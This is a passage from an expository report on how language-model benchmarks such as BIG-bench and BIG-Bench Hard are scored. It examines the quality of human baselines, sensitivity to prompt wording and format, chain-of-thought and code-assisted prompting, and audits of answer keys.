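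Persian reading is the clearest case. The raters averaged 1.5%, which is lower than random guessing would get on any of the multiple-choice formats described earlier, so they presumably had to write their answers. The simplest explanation is that most of them couldn't read Persian. The best rater, who scored 30%, may have known some Persian, or may have used a translation website and then struggled to match the expected answer exactly. PaLM's score of 49.2% is therefore weak evidence of whether it read Persian as well as a Persian speaker. The same doubt applies to identifying languages, where the average rater scored 16.1%.

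Other benchmarks have better human baselines. *TASE* (2025), a test in Chinese, English and Korean, recruited three adult native speakers of each language, who could read the questions. That is a small group, and the paper's statistical check covers whether its 200 sampled questions represent the full set, not whether the speakers represent other people. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which tests whether models understand implied meanings in Slovene, collected at least six human answers to each of 300 questions. People averaged about 85%, with accuracy as low as 67% on one type of question. Comparing a model's score with that 85% is much more informative than comparing PaLM's 49.2% with 1.5%.

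### What "solved by humans" rests on

Only the best rater fully solved SIT, but one perfect score is enough to show that the questions make sense, the answer key is mostly right, and a person can do the task. But the best rater scored zero on the linguistics puzzles, so the puzzles may have been too hard, or the scoring may have rejected reasonable answers. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a model's zero on them.

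The best human score doesn't show how many people could match it. It also tends to rise with the number of people tested, even if they are no more able. If raters' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Reports of a "best human" score therefore need to include the number of people tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers requiring a system to match the highest human score in the sample, and notes that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

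Short tests make the problem worse, and BIG-bench's raters can't have answered all the questions. The fact-checking task in BIG-bench Lite has 54,668 questions in TensorFlow's catalogue, and the best rater scored 100%. Nobody checked that many facts without a mistake, so that rater must have answered a sample, perhaps a small one. Some of the other best scores are also consistent with short batches. For example, 88.9% is eight out of nine, though 80 out of 90 would give the same figure.

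Luck could explain a perfect score on some tasks. On a two-option task, such as the one about speakers in a play, a person who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five questions right. If a few dozen raters each answered a very short batch of questions, a perfect score from one of them would be unsurprising even if none of them could do the task.

SIT is much less vulnerable to this because each question has five options. Only one guesser in 3,125 would get five out of five SIT questions right, so unless the batches were tiny, the best SIT rater almost certainly knew how to do the task. The best score therefore shows that a person can solve SIT, but the average doesn't show whether most people can.

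### Who the raters were

Norelli calls the raters experts and their scores a robust baseline. The thesis doesn't give the number of raters or their field of expertise. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes them only as a team of humans who could search the internet as they worked.

The "expert" raters can't have been experts in every subject, since the average rater scored 13.7% on the debugging task and apparently couldn't read Persian. Perhaps they were experienced at rating text instead.

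Searching the internet helps far more on some tasks than on others. A rater can look up a Hindu god, or find the text of a play and see who speaks each line, which may be how somebody got 100% on a task where the average was close to guessing. Searching doesn't help with a SIT question, because its rows of shapes appear nowhere else. PaLM had no search engine, so on factual tasks it worked from memory while raters could look things up. Even so, the average rater scored below PaLM on many of them. Many raters may not have bothered to search.

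The sources also disagree about how many tasks the human raters did. Norelli writes that SIT was one of 24 tasks, out of 204, that were also tested on people. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reads as though people did all 204. The figure of 24 must be too low, because Narang and Chowdhery's comparison with people covered 58 tasks, and at least 67 have human baselines. The 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard also have human scores, since they were chosen by comparing models with the average rater, as systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard* explains. They include causal judgement and sarcasm detection, neither of which is among Norelli's 24. The most likely explanation is that Norelli mistook the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Lite for the full list of tasks with human scores.

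### What a good human baseline needs

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed a large sample of published human baselines and drew up a checklist for designing and reporting them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports their conclusion that comparisons between people and models routinely leave out essential details. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults the review found: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and unreported uncertainty.

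*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, draws on the same recommendations. BIG-bench predates it and covers other subjects, but its requirements for human baselines are general enough to apply:

| What to report | What Norelli and *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* report for BIG-bench |
|---|---|
| Number of people | No figure |
| Qualifications | "Expert", with no field |
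| How they were recruited | Nothing |
| Time allowed and time spent | Nothing |
| Pay or other incentives | Nothing |
| Tools and resources | Internet search |
| Uncertainty of the human scores | None, only an average and a best score |
| Differences between the human and model tests | Nothing, though people must have answered fewer questions on the largest tasks |

The missing details can change a result substantially. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who were native English speakers scored 69.0%, or 68.5% if they described themselves as experts in English. Local students, for whom English was a second language, scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would beat the "average human" if the comparison group were the crowdworkers, but not if it were the students. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers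 misunderstood what expertise meant, which is a good reason to be wary of the word "expert" on BIG-bench too.

Pay and time matter because a careful answer takes effort. A SIT question can require ten separate checks, and a rater paid by the question earns more by guessing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that poorly motivated people produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more capable than it is. If that happened here, PaLM's 17 wins were partly due to the raters' lack of effort.

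A human baseline also depends on how individual answers are combined. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, an older collection of ten language-understanding tasks. On one task, the baseline was the majority answer of four native speakers on all 166 test questions. On others, it was the majority answer of five crowdworkers on 100 questions. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each have a 70% chance of getting a two-option question right, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. The same five people could therefore give a baseline of 70% if their scores are averaged, 84% if they vote, or another figure if only the best individual score is used.

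Even careful studies may be unable to give people and models quite the same test. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a test of Romanian grammar, had people choose between sentences in a custom-built interface, and warns that their accuracy is not directly comparable with the models'. SIT has a similar mismatch if people saw coloured shapes on a screen while PaLM received bytes.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that measures judgement in choosing research experiments, has a well-documented "best human" score. It recruited 24 people with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best of two or three attempts is still a noisy figure, but readers can allow for that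 because they know how it was obtained.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes replacing the single human score with the percentage of people whom the AI system outperforms. The comparison group would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, tested under the same conditions as the system. On SIT, this would show whether a fifth of people solve everything or everyone does slightly better than chance, which the average alone can't show.

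Romero and colleagues want to compare models with the whole world's population, using a scale that works across benchmarks. They define a question's difficulty as

level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would answer correctly)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. No one can test the whole world, so the method uses a language model to adjust the results of existing tests for differences in age, schooling, language and so on. The method was checked by predicting the results of a full sample from those of subgroups, and the reported errors were low for the best versions. It still relies on a language model's estimates about people who never took the test. Multiple-choice questions would also need a correction for chance. A fifth of the world would get a SIT question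 right by guessing, so without the correction no SIT question could rise above level 0.7, however hard it was.

BIG-bench's most damaging omission is the number of raters. If a fifth of the SIT raters solved everything and the rest guessed, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 33 points. With ten raters, the average would have a standard error of about 10 points. The 15-point gap between the average rater and PaLM would then be only 1.5 standard errors, no more convincing than PaLM's lead over chance. With 30 raters, the gap would be 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonably solid.

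BIG-Bench Hard has the same weakness, because the raters' gaps in knowledge affected which tasks counted as hard. On Persian reading, a model needed to score only 2% to beat the average rater. Fluent Persian speakers would have scored far higher, and the task might then have counted as hard.

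## How much does the way of asking change the score?

A model's score depends on the prompt, just as a human baseline depends on the raters. On the same questions from the 23 BBH tasks, one OpenAI model from late 2022 scored 13 points below the average human rater when it had to answer immediately, and four points above when it could write out its reasoning first.

### What an evaluator chooses

An evaluator who turns a benchmark question into a prompt makes at least five choices: the instruction, the worked examples and their order, the format of the answer, how much the model may write before answering, and the rule for finding the answer in the model's output. These choices often differ between papers that use the same benchmark. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) puts each of its 6,511 BBH questions between the words "Question" and "Answer" and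 adds nothing else. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) tells the model to think step by step and to put "The answer is:" before its final answer. Scores from these two set-ups are not directly comparable.

Small changes in how a question is asked can change a model's score a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of whether GPT-3 could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending only on the order of the worked examples. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

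The extraction rule is easy to overlook because it applies only after the model has answered. Suppose a program gives credit only for the text "(D)". A model that writes "The sentence about the blue square fits both rows" has solved the SIT question worked through earlier, but it gets no credit.

### One BBH question asked in three ways

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt for every BBH task. The table shows how each one presents the answer to the Boolean expression "not ( ( not not True ) )", with the text slightly shortened.

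| Prompt | Response shown to the model |
|---|---|
| Answer only | False. |
| Chain of thought | Brackets come first, then "not", "and" and "or". Let A = not not True. Then A = not False = True. The whole expression is not A = not True = False. |
| Invalid chain of thought | Brackets come first, then "not", "and" and "or". English doesn't allow multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". By the same logic, "not ( not True )" becomes "not True", which is False. |

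The invalid version reaches the right answer because it drops "not" twice, and the second omission cancels the first.

### What written reasoning did to BBH scores

Before 2022, few-shot prompts usually showed example questions with only their answers. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning steps to the examples, and large models then wrote similar steps before answering new questions. With this kind of prompt, PaLM 540B scored 95.4% on a BIG-bench task that asks whether sentences about sports are plausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

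Chain-of-thought prompting had a large effect on BBH, where the best earlier model had not beaten the average rater on any of the 23 tasks. With chain of thought, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 tasks and OpenAI's Codex, a model trained heavily on code, did so on 17, according to the published figures as restated in *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024), a report on an unrelated model.

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller results for text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model mentioned at the start of this section. The table shows its scores in per cent when each prompt included three worked examples from the same task. The last column is for a method, explained below, in which the model writes code.

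| BBH tasks | Average rater | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 68 | 55 | 72 | 84 |
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 64 | 41 | 71 | 95 |
| 12 language tasks | 71 | 67 | 74 | 74 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65 | 25 | 72 | 100 |
| Web of lies | 81 | 54 | 100 | 97 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| Formal fallacies | 91 | 56 | 56 | 55 |
| Funny misspellings of names | 78 | 76 | 70 | 55 |

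The model beat the average rater on six of the 23 tasks when answering directly, 15 with chain of thought, and 18 with Chain of Code. About four-fifths of the gain from chain of thought was on the algorithmic tasks, which need several exact steps. The language tasks gained less on average, though four of them, including one on working out dates, gained at least 20 points. Chain of thought made no difference on formal fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid. The model scored 56% on that task, which is close to guessing because there are only two options. The paper's table lists chance as 25%, which looks like a mistake.

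Two rows are especially relevant to SIT. In tracking shuffled objects, the model has to work out who holds what after a series of swaps. In web of lies, it has to work out whether the last person in a chain of accusations is telling the truth. Chance is 23% on the first task and 50% on the second, and the answer-only scores were within four points of that. The model got 72% and 100% when it could write before answering, so its low answer-only scores didn't mean it was unable to do the tasks. PaLM also had to answer SIT questions without writing anything first, so its score may understate what it could do, though nobody appears to have tested this.

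Answering directly can hide much of what a model can do, because the model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If the answer is its first token, it has to work through all the swaps within that one calculation. Writing down who holds what after each swap lets it use that result to work out the next one.

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To test whether the extra tokens helped simply by giving the model more calculation, they had it write a row of dots before the answer. To test whether the reasoning in the examples just helped it recall relevant knowledge, they moved the reasoning to after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as answering directly, which suggests that the benefit comes from writing meaningful steps before the answer. The method also needed models of around 100 billion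 parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Wei and colleagues conclude. But the worked examples complicate the comparison, because they show the model how to solve the task as well as inviting it to reason. When Li and colleagues took the examples from other BBH tasks, text-davinci-003 scored 50% with direct answers and 55% with chain of thought, a gain of five points, down from 17 with examples from the same task. GPT-4 depended less on the examples, and its gain fell from 19 points to 14.

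### Worked examples with bad logic

If models learn how to reason from the worked examples, bad reasoning in those examples should lower their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving Codex all the BBH tasks with each of three prompts. The invalid examples contained nonsensical steps but ended in the right answers. Averaged over the tasks, valid chain of thought scored highest, invalid chain of thought came close behind, and answering directly scored lowest. The researchers did not revise their invalid examples, so better-chosen ones might have scored higher.

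Some of the original BBH prompts also contained invalid reasoning. One arithmetic example replaced −41 with −61 for no reason, then multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123. The correct product is 183, but 123 is the right answer to the question. At least three of the 23 tasks had an error like this, and the people who wrote the prompts confirmed all three. Some of the best-known evidence that models benefit from reasoning therefore came from prompts that contained logical errors.

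Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the improvement, and their experiment supports this, at least for Codex. It doesn't show that the model's own reasoning was invalid or irrelevant, because the researchers changed the examples and measured the final answers. The examples may have only prompted Codex to write out steps, and those steps may have been valid. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, reasoning written after the answer didn't help, which suggests that what the model writes before its answer matters.

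The invalid examples still contained much useful content. The Boolean one gives the correct order of operations, breaks the expression into parts and reaches the correct answer. Li and colleagues' result suggests that such content matters, since most of the gain disappeared when the examples came from other tasks, though they used a different model. Most likely, examples show a model what sort of steps to write, and a capable enough model can fill in the logic itself.

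A higher score with chain-of-thought prompting is good evidence that the model can solve the problems when prompted this way, but much weaker evidence that it learned a method from the prompt. Finding out whether the written steps produced the answer requires other experiments.

### Letting the model run code

Chain of Code goes further than chain of thought by letting the model hand some of the work to a computer. For example, when asked how many objects in a list are fruit, the model writes a short Python program that calls a function named "is_fruit" on each object and adds up the results. Python runs every line it can, but it has no function for recognising fruit, so the language model supplies the result of that line and Python continues from there.

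With this method, text-davinci-003 averaged 84% on BBH. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system. With Python alone, the average fell to 48%, because Python can't run a line that checks whether a sentence is sarcastic. When the model simulated all the code without Python, the average was 57%, or 63% if the model also wrote down the value of each variable as it went. The improvement therefore came from dividing the work between Python and the model.

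The most striking case is multi-step arithmetic, where the score rose from 0% with direct answers to 48% with chain of thought and 100% with code. The best human rater scored 25%. But the 100% score measures the model and Python together, because the model translates the problem into code and Python does the arithmetic. The raters had no such help, so comparing their scores with this one isn't fair. Code should be allowed when testing whether a problem can be solved with a given model, but not when testing how well the model does arithmetic by itself.

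Using code can also lower the score. On funny misspellings, where the solver picks the humorous change to a name, the score fell from 76% with direct answers to 55% with code. Code would probably work well on SIT, since "at least one blue square to the right of a triangle" is easy to write as a line of code.

### Small changes in format and wording

Reasoning and code change what the model can do before it answers. Other changes to a prompt shouldn't matter at all. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the instruction, the worked examples and their order the same and changed only things like colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the labels on options. For each task they tried ten formats and calculated the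 spread:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 points. For Meta's LLaMA-2 models, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every set-up, and the largest spread for the 13-billion-parameter version was 76 points. More worked examples, larger models and training to follow instructions didn't eliminate the spread. In a search of 320 formats with GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

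In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to classify passages by four types of stereotype. It scored 4.3% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model did far worse than chance with the colons.

The best format for one model was often not the best for another, which makes rankings unreliable. If one of LLaMA-2's two larger versions beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the losing version would win by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A standard error like the one calculated for PaLM's SIT score doesn't account for this, because it only measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions.

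Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied wording instead, and 29 of their 39 tasks came from BIG-bench. They used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases of the instructions for 15 BBH tasks and checked them by hand, which left about 175 per task. For 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, they used between 7 and 12 paraphrases that other researchers had written. Their measure of agreement between rankings is Kendall's W:

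W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / ( m²(n³ − n) )

Here m is the number of wordings, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over the wordings, and R̄ is the average of these sums. If every wording ranks the models in the same order, W is 1. If the order is different each time, the sums are nearly equal and W is close to 0.

On the BBH tasks, W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. On one of them, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. On BIG-bench Lite, rankings ranged from very unstable (0.32, on questions whose answers may be unknown) to very stable (0.91, on logical deduction). The task about speakers in a play had one of the least stable rankings (0.36), and PaLM and the average rater both scored close to chance on it. When all the models are more or less guessing, tiny differences decide their order, so the low W there may reflect an uninformative task more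 than the models' sensitivity to wording.

Small changes in wording or punctuation can also change a single model's score by tens of points. When the instruction asked for a word that "lacks" a letter instead of one that "excludes" it, Flan-T5-large lost 28 points on average, while Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same model, gained 46. Replacing a comma with a colon in a question about which of two words rhymes with a third raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%.

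These studies mostly tested small models that are now old. The 16 models in Mizrahi and colleagues' main experiment had at most 15 billion parameters. But some larger models of the period were just as sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for LLaMA-2's 70-billion-parameter chat version.

### Is it the model or the scoring?

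The rhyming score of 8% is suspicious, because guessing between two words would get about half the questions right. A model that gets 8% is either consistently choosing the wrong word or, more likely, answering in a form the scoring program doesn't accept.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the answers by two methods. The conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, or searched the model's text for a fixed pattern. In the other, a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

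On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% by the conventional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. A judge was not always necessary, since on a mathematics benchmark a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

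This is a strong objection to the earlier studies, and Sclar and colleagues' own data partly support it. In their tests, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the output had to begin with the expected answer, and 11% did when they compared the probabilities of the options instead. The scoring rule therefore accounts for much of the sensitivity, but not all of it.

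In Hua and colleagues' comparison, the two scoring methods also differ in what the model does on multiple-choice questions. It writes nothing under the conventional method, but it writes an answer for the judge and can explain its reasoning as it does so. Some of the added stability could come from this difference rather than from the scoring.

Their human check also shows that a stable average can hide unstable answers. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were either right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% were. On the rest, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and these changes must have largely cancelled out in the average. This matters little to an evaluator who cares only about the total, but it is a problem for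 anyone who wants to know whether the model can solve a particular question.

### Newer models

The latest models score above 90% on BBH, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), and recent studies of sensitivity use other benchmarks. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC and GPQA. They added typos, split and merged words, padded prompts with spaces and quotation marks, added irrelevant context, and paraphrased questions. For each kind of change, they recorded the largest drop from the original score. These are some of the averages over the six benchmarks, in points:

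| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These drops are much smaller than the worst cases from 2023, but large enough to matter when competing models are a point or two apart. Claude's tiny drop with paraphrases fits Hua and colleagues' argument, but GPT-5's drop of nearly six points doesn't. Typos lowered scores more than paraphrases did in every model tested. They are a slightly different problem, since users often make typos but benchmark authors don't usually choose to include them.

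Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A question adds nothing to the second part if the model gets it right with every prompt or wrong with every prompt, and adds the most if the model gets it right with half of them. The second part made up more than a quarter of the total for GPT-5 and Claude, and about half for most of the open models. Each prompt ran only once, so some of the second part may come from randomness in the models' output.

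Written reasoning can raise a model's score by a lot without making it much less sensitive to wording. Word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.8 points on average without chain of thought and by 2.4 points with it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at a robot's actions and score how well those actions carry out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent when the instruction was reworded, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. These results don't show how sensitive GPT-5 would be if it reasoned at length, because Romanou and colleagues kept its reasoning to a minimum.

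### Asking the model to reconsider

An evaluator can also change a score by asking a follow-up question after the first answer. Pawitan and Holmes asked the model to think again carefully after each answer on two BBH tasks with two-option questions. The causal judgement task has 187 questions about whether people would say that one event caused another, and the formal fallacies task has 250 questions.

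| Model | Task | First answer right | Answers changed | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Causal judgement | 67% | 17% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Formal fallacies | 62% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Causal judgement | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Formal fallacies | 66% | 88% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Causal judgement | 68% | 87% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Formal fallacies | 68% | 98% | 33% |

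Mistral scored 33%, far below chance, because it changed nearly every answer the second time. With two options, changing every answer turns a score of 68% into 32%, so the drop does not reflect a loss of knowledge.

How often answers changed depended heavily on how the researchers asked. On causal judgement, Mistral changed 87% of its answers after a plain request to think again. When the researchers explained in the request that they always ask for a double check, it changed 71%. When they first asked for a confidence score and then made the same request, it changed 1%. A request to think again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, and stating high confidence may commit the model to its first answer. The model had received no new evidence about the question, so it was responding to the conversation.

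The confidence scores were also uninformative. On formal fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100 out of 100, although about a third of their answers were wrong.

Pawitan and Holmes point out that a model can seem better at correcting itself than it is if evaluators ask it to reconsider only its wrong answers. When asked to reconsider on formal fallacies, GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers, but it also changed 83% of its right ones. For a fair test, evaluators have to ask the same follow-up question after every answer. The models date from 2024 and were told to be brief, so these rates may not hold for models that check their work at length before they answer.

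### How to report a score over several prompts

An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by using several reasonable prompts, chosen before seeing any results, and reporting all the scores. In an example with invented numbers, models A and B answer the same 200 questions with each of five prompts, and a program extracts the answers.

| Prompt (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
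| 1. Short instruction | 66% | 60% |
| 2. Longer instruction | 62% | 62% |
| 3. Options numbered instead of lettered | 68% | 61% |
| 4. Answer in a full sentence | 30% | 59% |
| 5. Worked examples in reverse order | 64% | 63% |
| Average | 58% | 61% |

Model B seems to be better on average, but A's score on prompt 4 is much lower than its other scores. The evaluator reads those answers and finds that A often gave the text of the right option without its label, which the program counted as wrong. After the evaluator corrects the extraction rule and applies it to both models and all five prompts, A scores 60% on prompt 4 and no other score changes. A now averages 64%, with a range of 60% to 68%, while B still averages 61%, with a range of 59% to 63%.

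Which figure to emphasise depends on the claim. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for comparing models in general, and the maximum for a developer who will use one fixed prompt. They also define a combined score that penalises a model whose best prompt is much better than its average:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

For A this is 0.68 × 0.96 = 0.65, and for B it is 0.63 × 0.98 = 0.62. The maximum is also the right figure for testing a claim that a model can't do a task, because one fair prompt that works refutes the claim. But the best of five scores is partly luck, so the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it on another.

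The evaluator still has to check whether A's three-point lead could be due to the choice of questions. To do this, the evaluator subtracts B's average over the five prompts from A's for each question. If these 200 differences have a standard deviation of 45 points, also an invented figure, the standard error of the lead is 45/√200, or 3.2 points. The lead is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't convincing. More prompts would barely help, because the result would still depend on the same 200 questions. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and a three-point lead would be convincing.

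## Do the tasks measure the reasoning they are named for?

A model's score can stay consistent across a hundred prompts and still be a poor measure of reasoning if the answer key is wrong or there is an easier way to get the right answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study traits they can't observe directly. A questionnaire on extraversion, for instance, might mostly measure people's willingness to tick "agree".

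*Measuring what Matters* breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. The claim that a model reasons mathematically depends on all three. BIG-bench often identifies the phenomenon by little more than the task's name.

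### Three names and the questions behind them

| BBH task | What the name promises | What the questions contain | Other routes to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | Spotting faulty arguments | 250 short arguments to mark valid or invalid | Guessing (50%); linking certain phrasings with one label |
| Causal judgement | Working out what caused an event | 187 stories, each with a yes-or-no question | Guessing (50%); remembering a published story |
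| Logical deduction | Drawing conclusions from premises | 750 puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects | Guessing (about 23%); matching words |

Pawitan and Holmes reproduce some of the questions. One from the formal fallacies task is introduced as "a perfectly valid argument". Its premise is that no schoolmate of Sondra is a stepsister of Pricilla, and its conclusion is that everyone who isn't a stepsister of Pricilla is a schoolmate of Sondra. This is invalid because someone can be neither. The premise implies only that no stepsister of Pricilla is a schoolmate of Sondra. The solver has to get the logic right and ignore the false claim of validity, which seems a fair test of the ability to recognize formal fallacies.

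Another question gives an argument with three premises about brands of soap and shampoo, using phrases such as "necessary for" and "at least one of these". This argument is also invalid, but a solver could easily get it wrong by losing track of who rarely uses which shampoo. With only two possible answers, a solver could also do fairly well without following the arguments. For example, if the longer arguments in the set happened to be mostly invalid, calling every long argument invalid would beat guessing.

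The causal judgement task is further from measuring what its name suggests. In one story, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red wire isn't. One day both do, the machine short-circuits, and the question is whether the black wire caused it. Physically, the two wires contributed equally. But the model has to answer as "a typical person" would, and people tend to blame whatever was out of place. So the expected answer is presumably no, and a model that answered yes because of the physics would be marked wrong.

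In a second story, a careless nurse gives the wrong drug to a man who has at most two months to live, and the question is whether this caused his "premature death". The answer depends partly on what counts as premature. The task measures how well a solver predicts people's everyday use of the word "cause". That ability is quite different from the ability of the gardener, who found out what was killing the seedlings by moving some of them.

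Of these tasks, logical deduction comes closest to measuring the reasoning it is named for. In an invented example, a crow, an owl and a robin sit on a branch. The owl is to the left of the crow, and the robin is on the far left. Which bird is on the far right? The order is robin, owl, crow, so the answer is the crow. But a solver could also notice that the clues use "left" to describe the owl and the robin, and pick the remaining bird without working out the order. This shortcut is less reliable in longer puzzles with mixed clues. BIG-Bench Extra Hard also criticizes BBH for allowing shortcuts.

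### When people disagree with the answer key

All of this assumes the answer key is right. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked the keys of seven BIG-bench tasks and two other tests by giving 30 questions from each to new participants. They recruited 117 people online and collected 2,685 answers. Participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100, for example from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic", instead of picking an option, and then rated their confidence on a second slider. An answer counted as agreeing with the key if it fell on the same side of the midpoint or, where each option had its own slider, if the key's option got the highest rating.

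| BIG-bench task | Possible answers | Agreement with the key | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% | 10 |
| Irony identification | 2 | 73% | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% | 7 |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 73% | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% | 11 |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 68% | 6 |
| Social support | 3 | 45% | 11 |

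The average over all nine tests was 69.7%. The paper describes the 45% on social support as below chance because it sets chance at 50%, but the task has three possible answers. A chance level of one third would be more appropriate, and 45% is above that.

Some of the answer keys look plainly wrong. The social support key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. Other questions have several good answers. In one, Jan searched the house because she was scared a robber could be there, and the question is why she did it. The key marks "was afraid of criminals" as correct, but most participants also thought "be safe" and "secure" were very likely. People split on whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic.

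An agreement rate of 73% could mean that about three-quarters of people agree with the key on every question, in which case a majority vote would reproduce the whole key. It could also mean that people agree almost unanimously with most of the keys and reject the rest. The examples suggest a mixture, so the 27% disagreement shouldn't be read as the share of keys that are wrong. Some questions have as few as six answers, which is too few to identify individual bad keys reliably. The sliders also add some noise, since a rating of 51 counts the same as a rating of 100.

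Ying and colleagues chose these tasks because they are subjective, so the results are a poor guide to BIG-bench as a whole. They are more worrying for causal judgement, which is also about people's ordinary judgements. The correct answer to a question about what a typical person would say is whatever a good survey of people finds. In formal fallacies, though, the Sondra argument would be invalid even if most people judged it valid.

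### Audits of the logic questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, audited 15 older benchmarks, including three logic tasks from BIG-bench: logical deduction, object counting and navigate (following directions). They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if any model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or missing information. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

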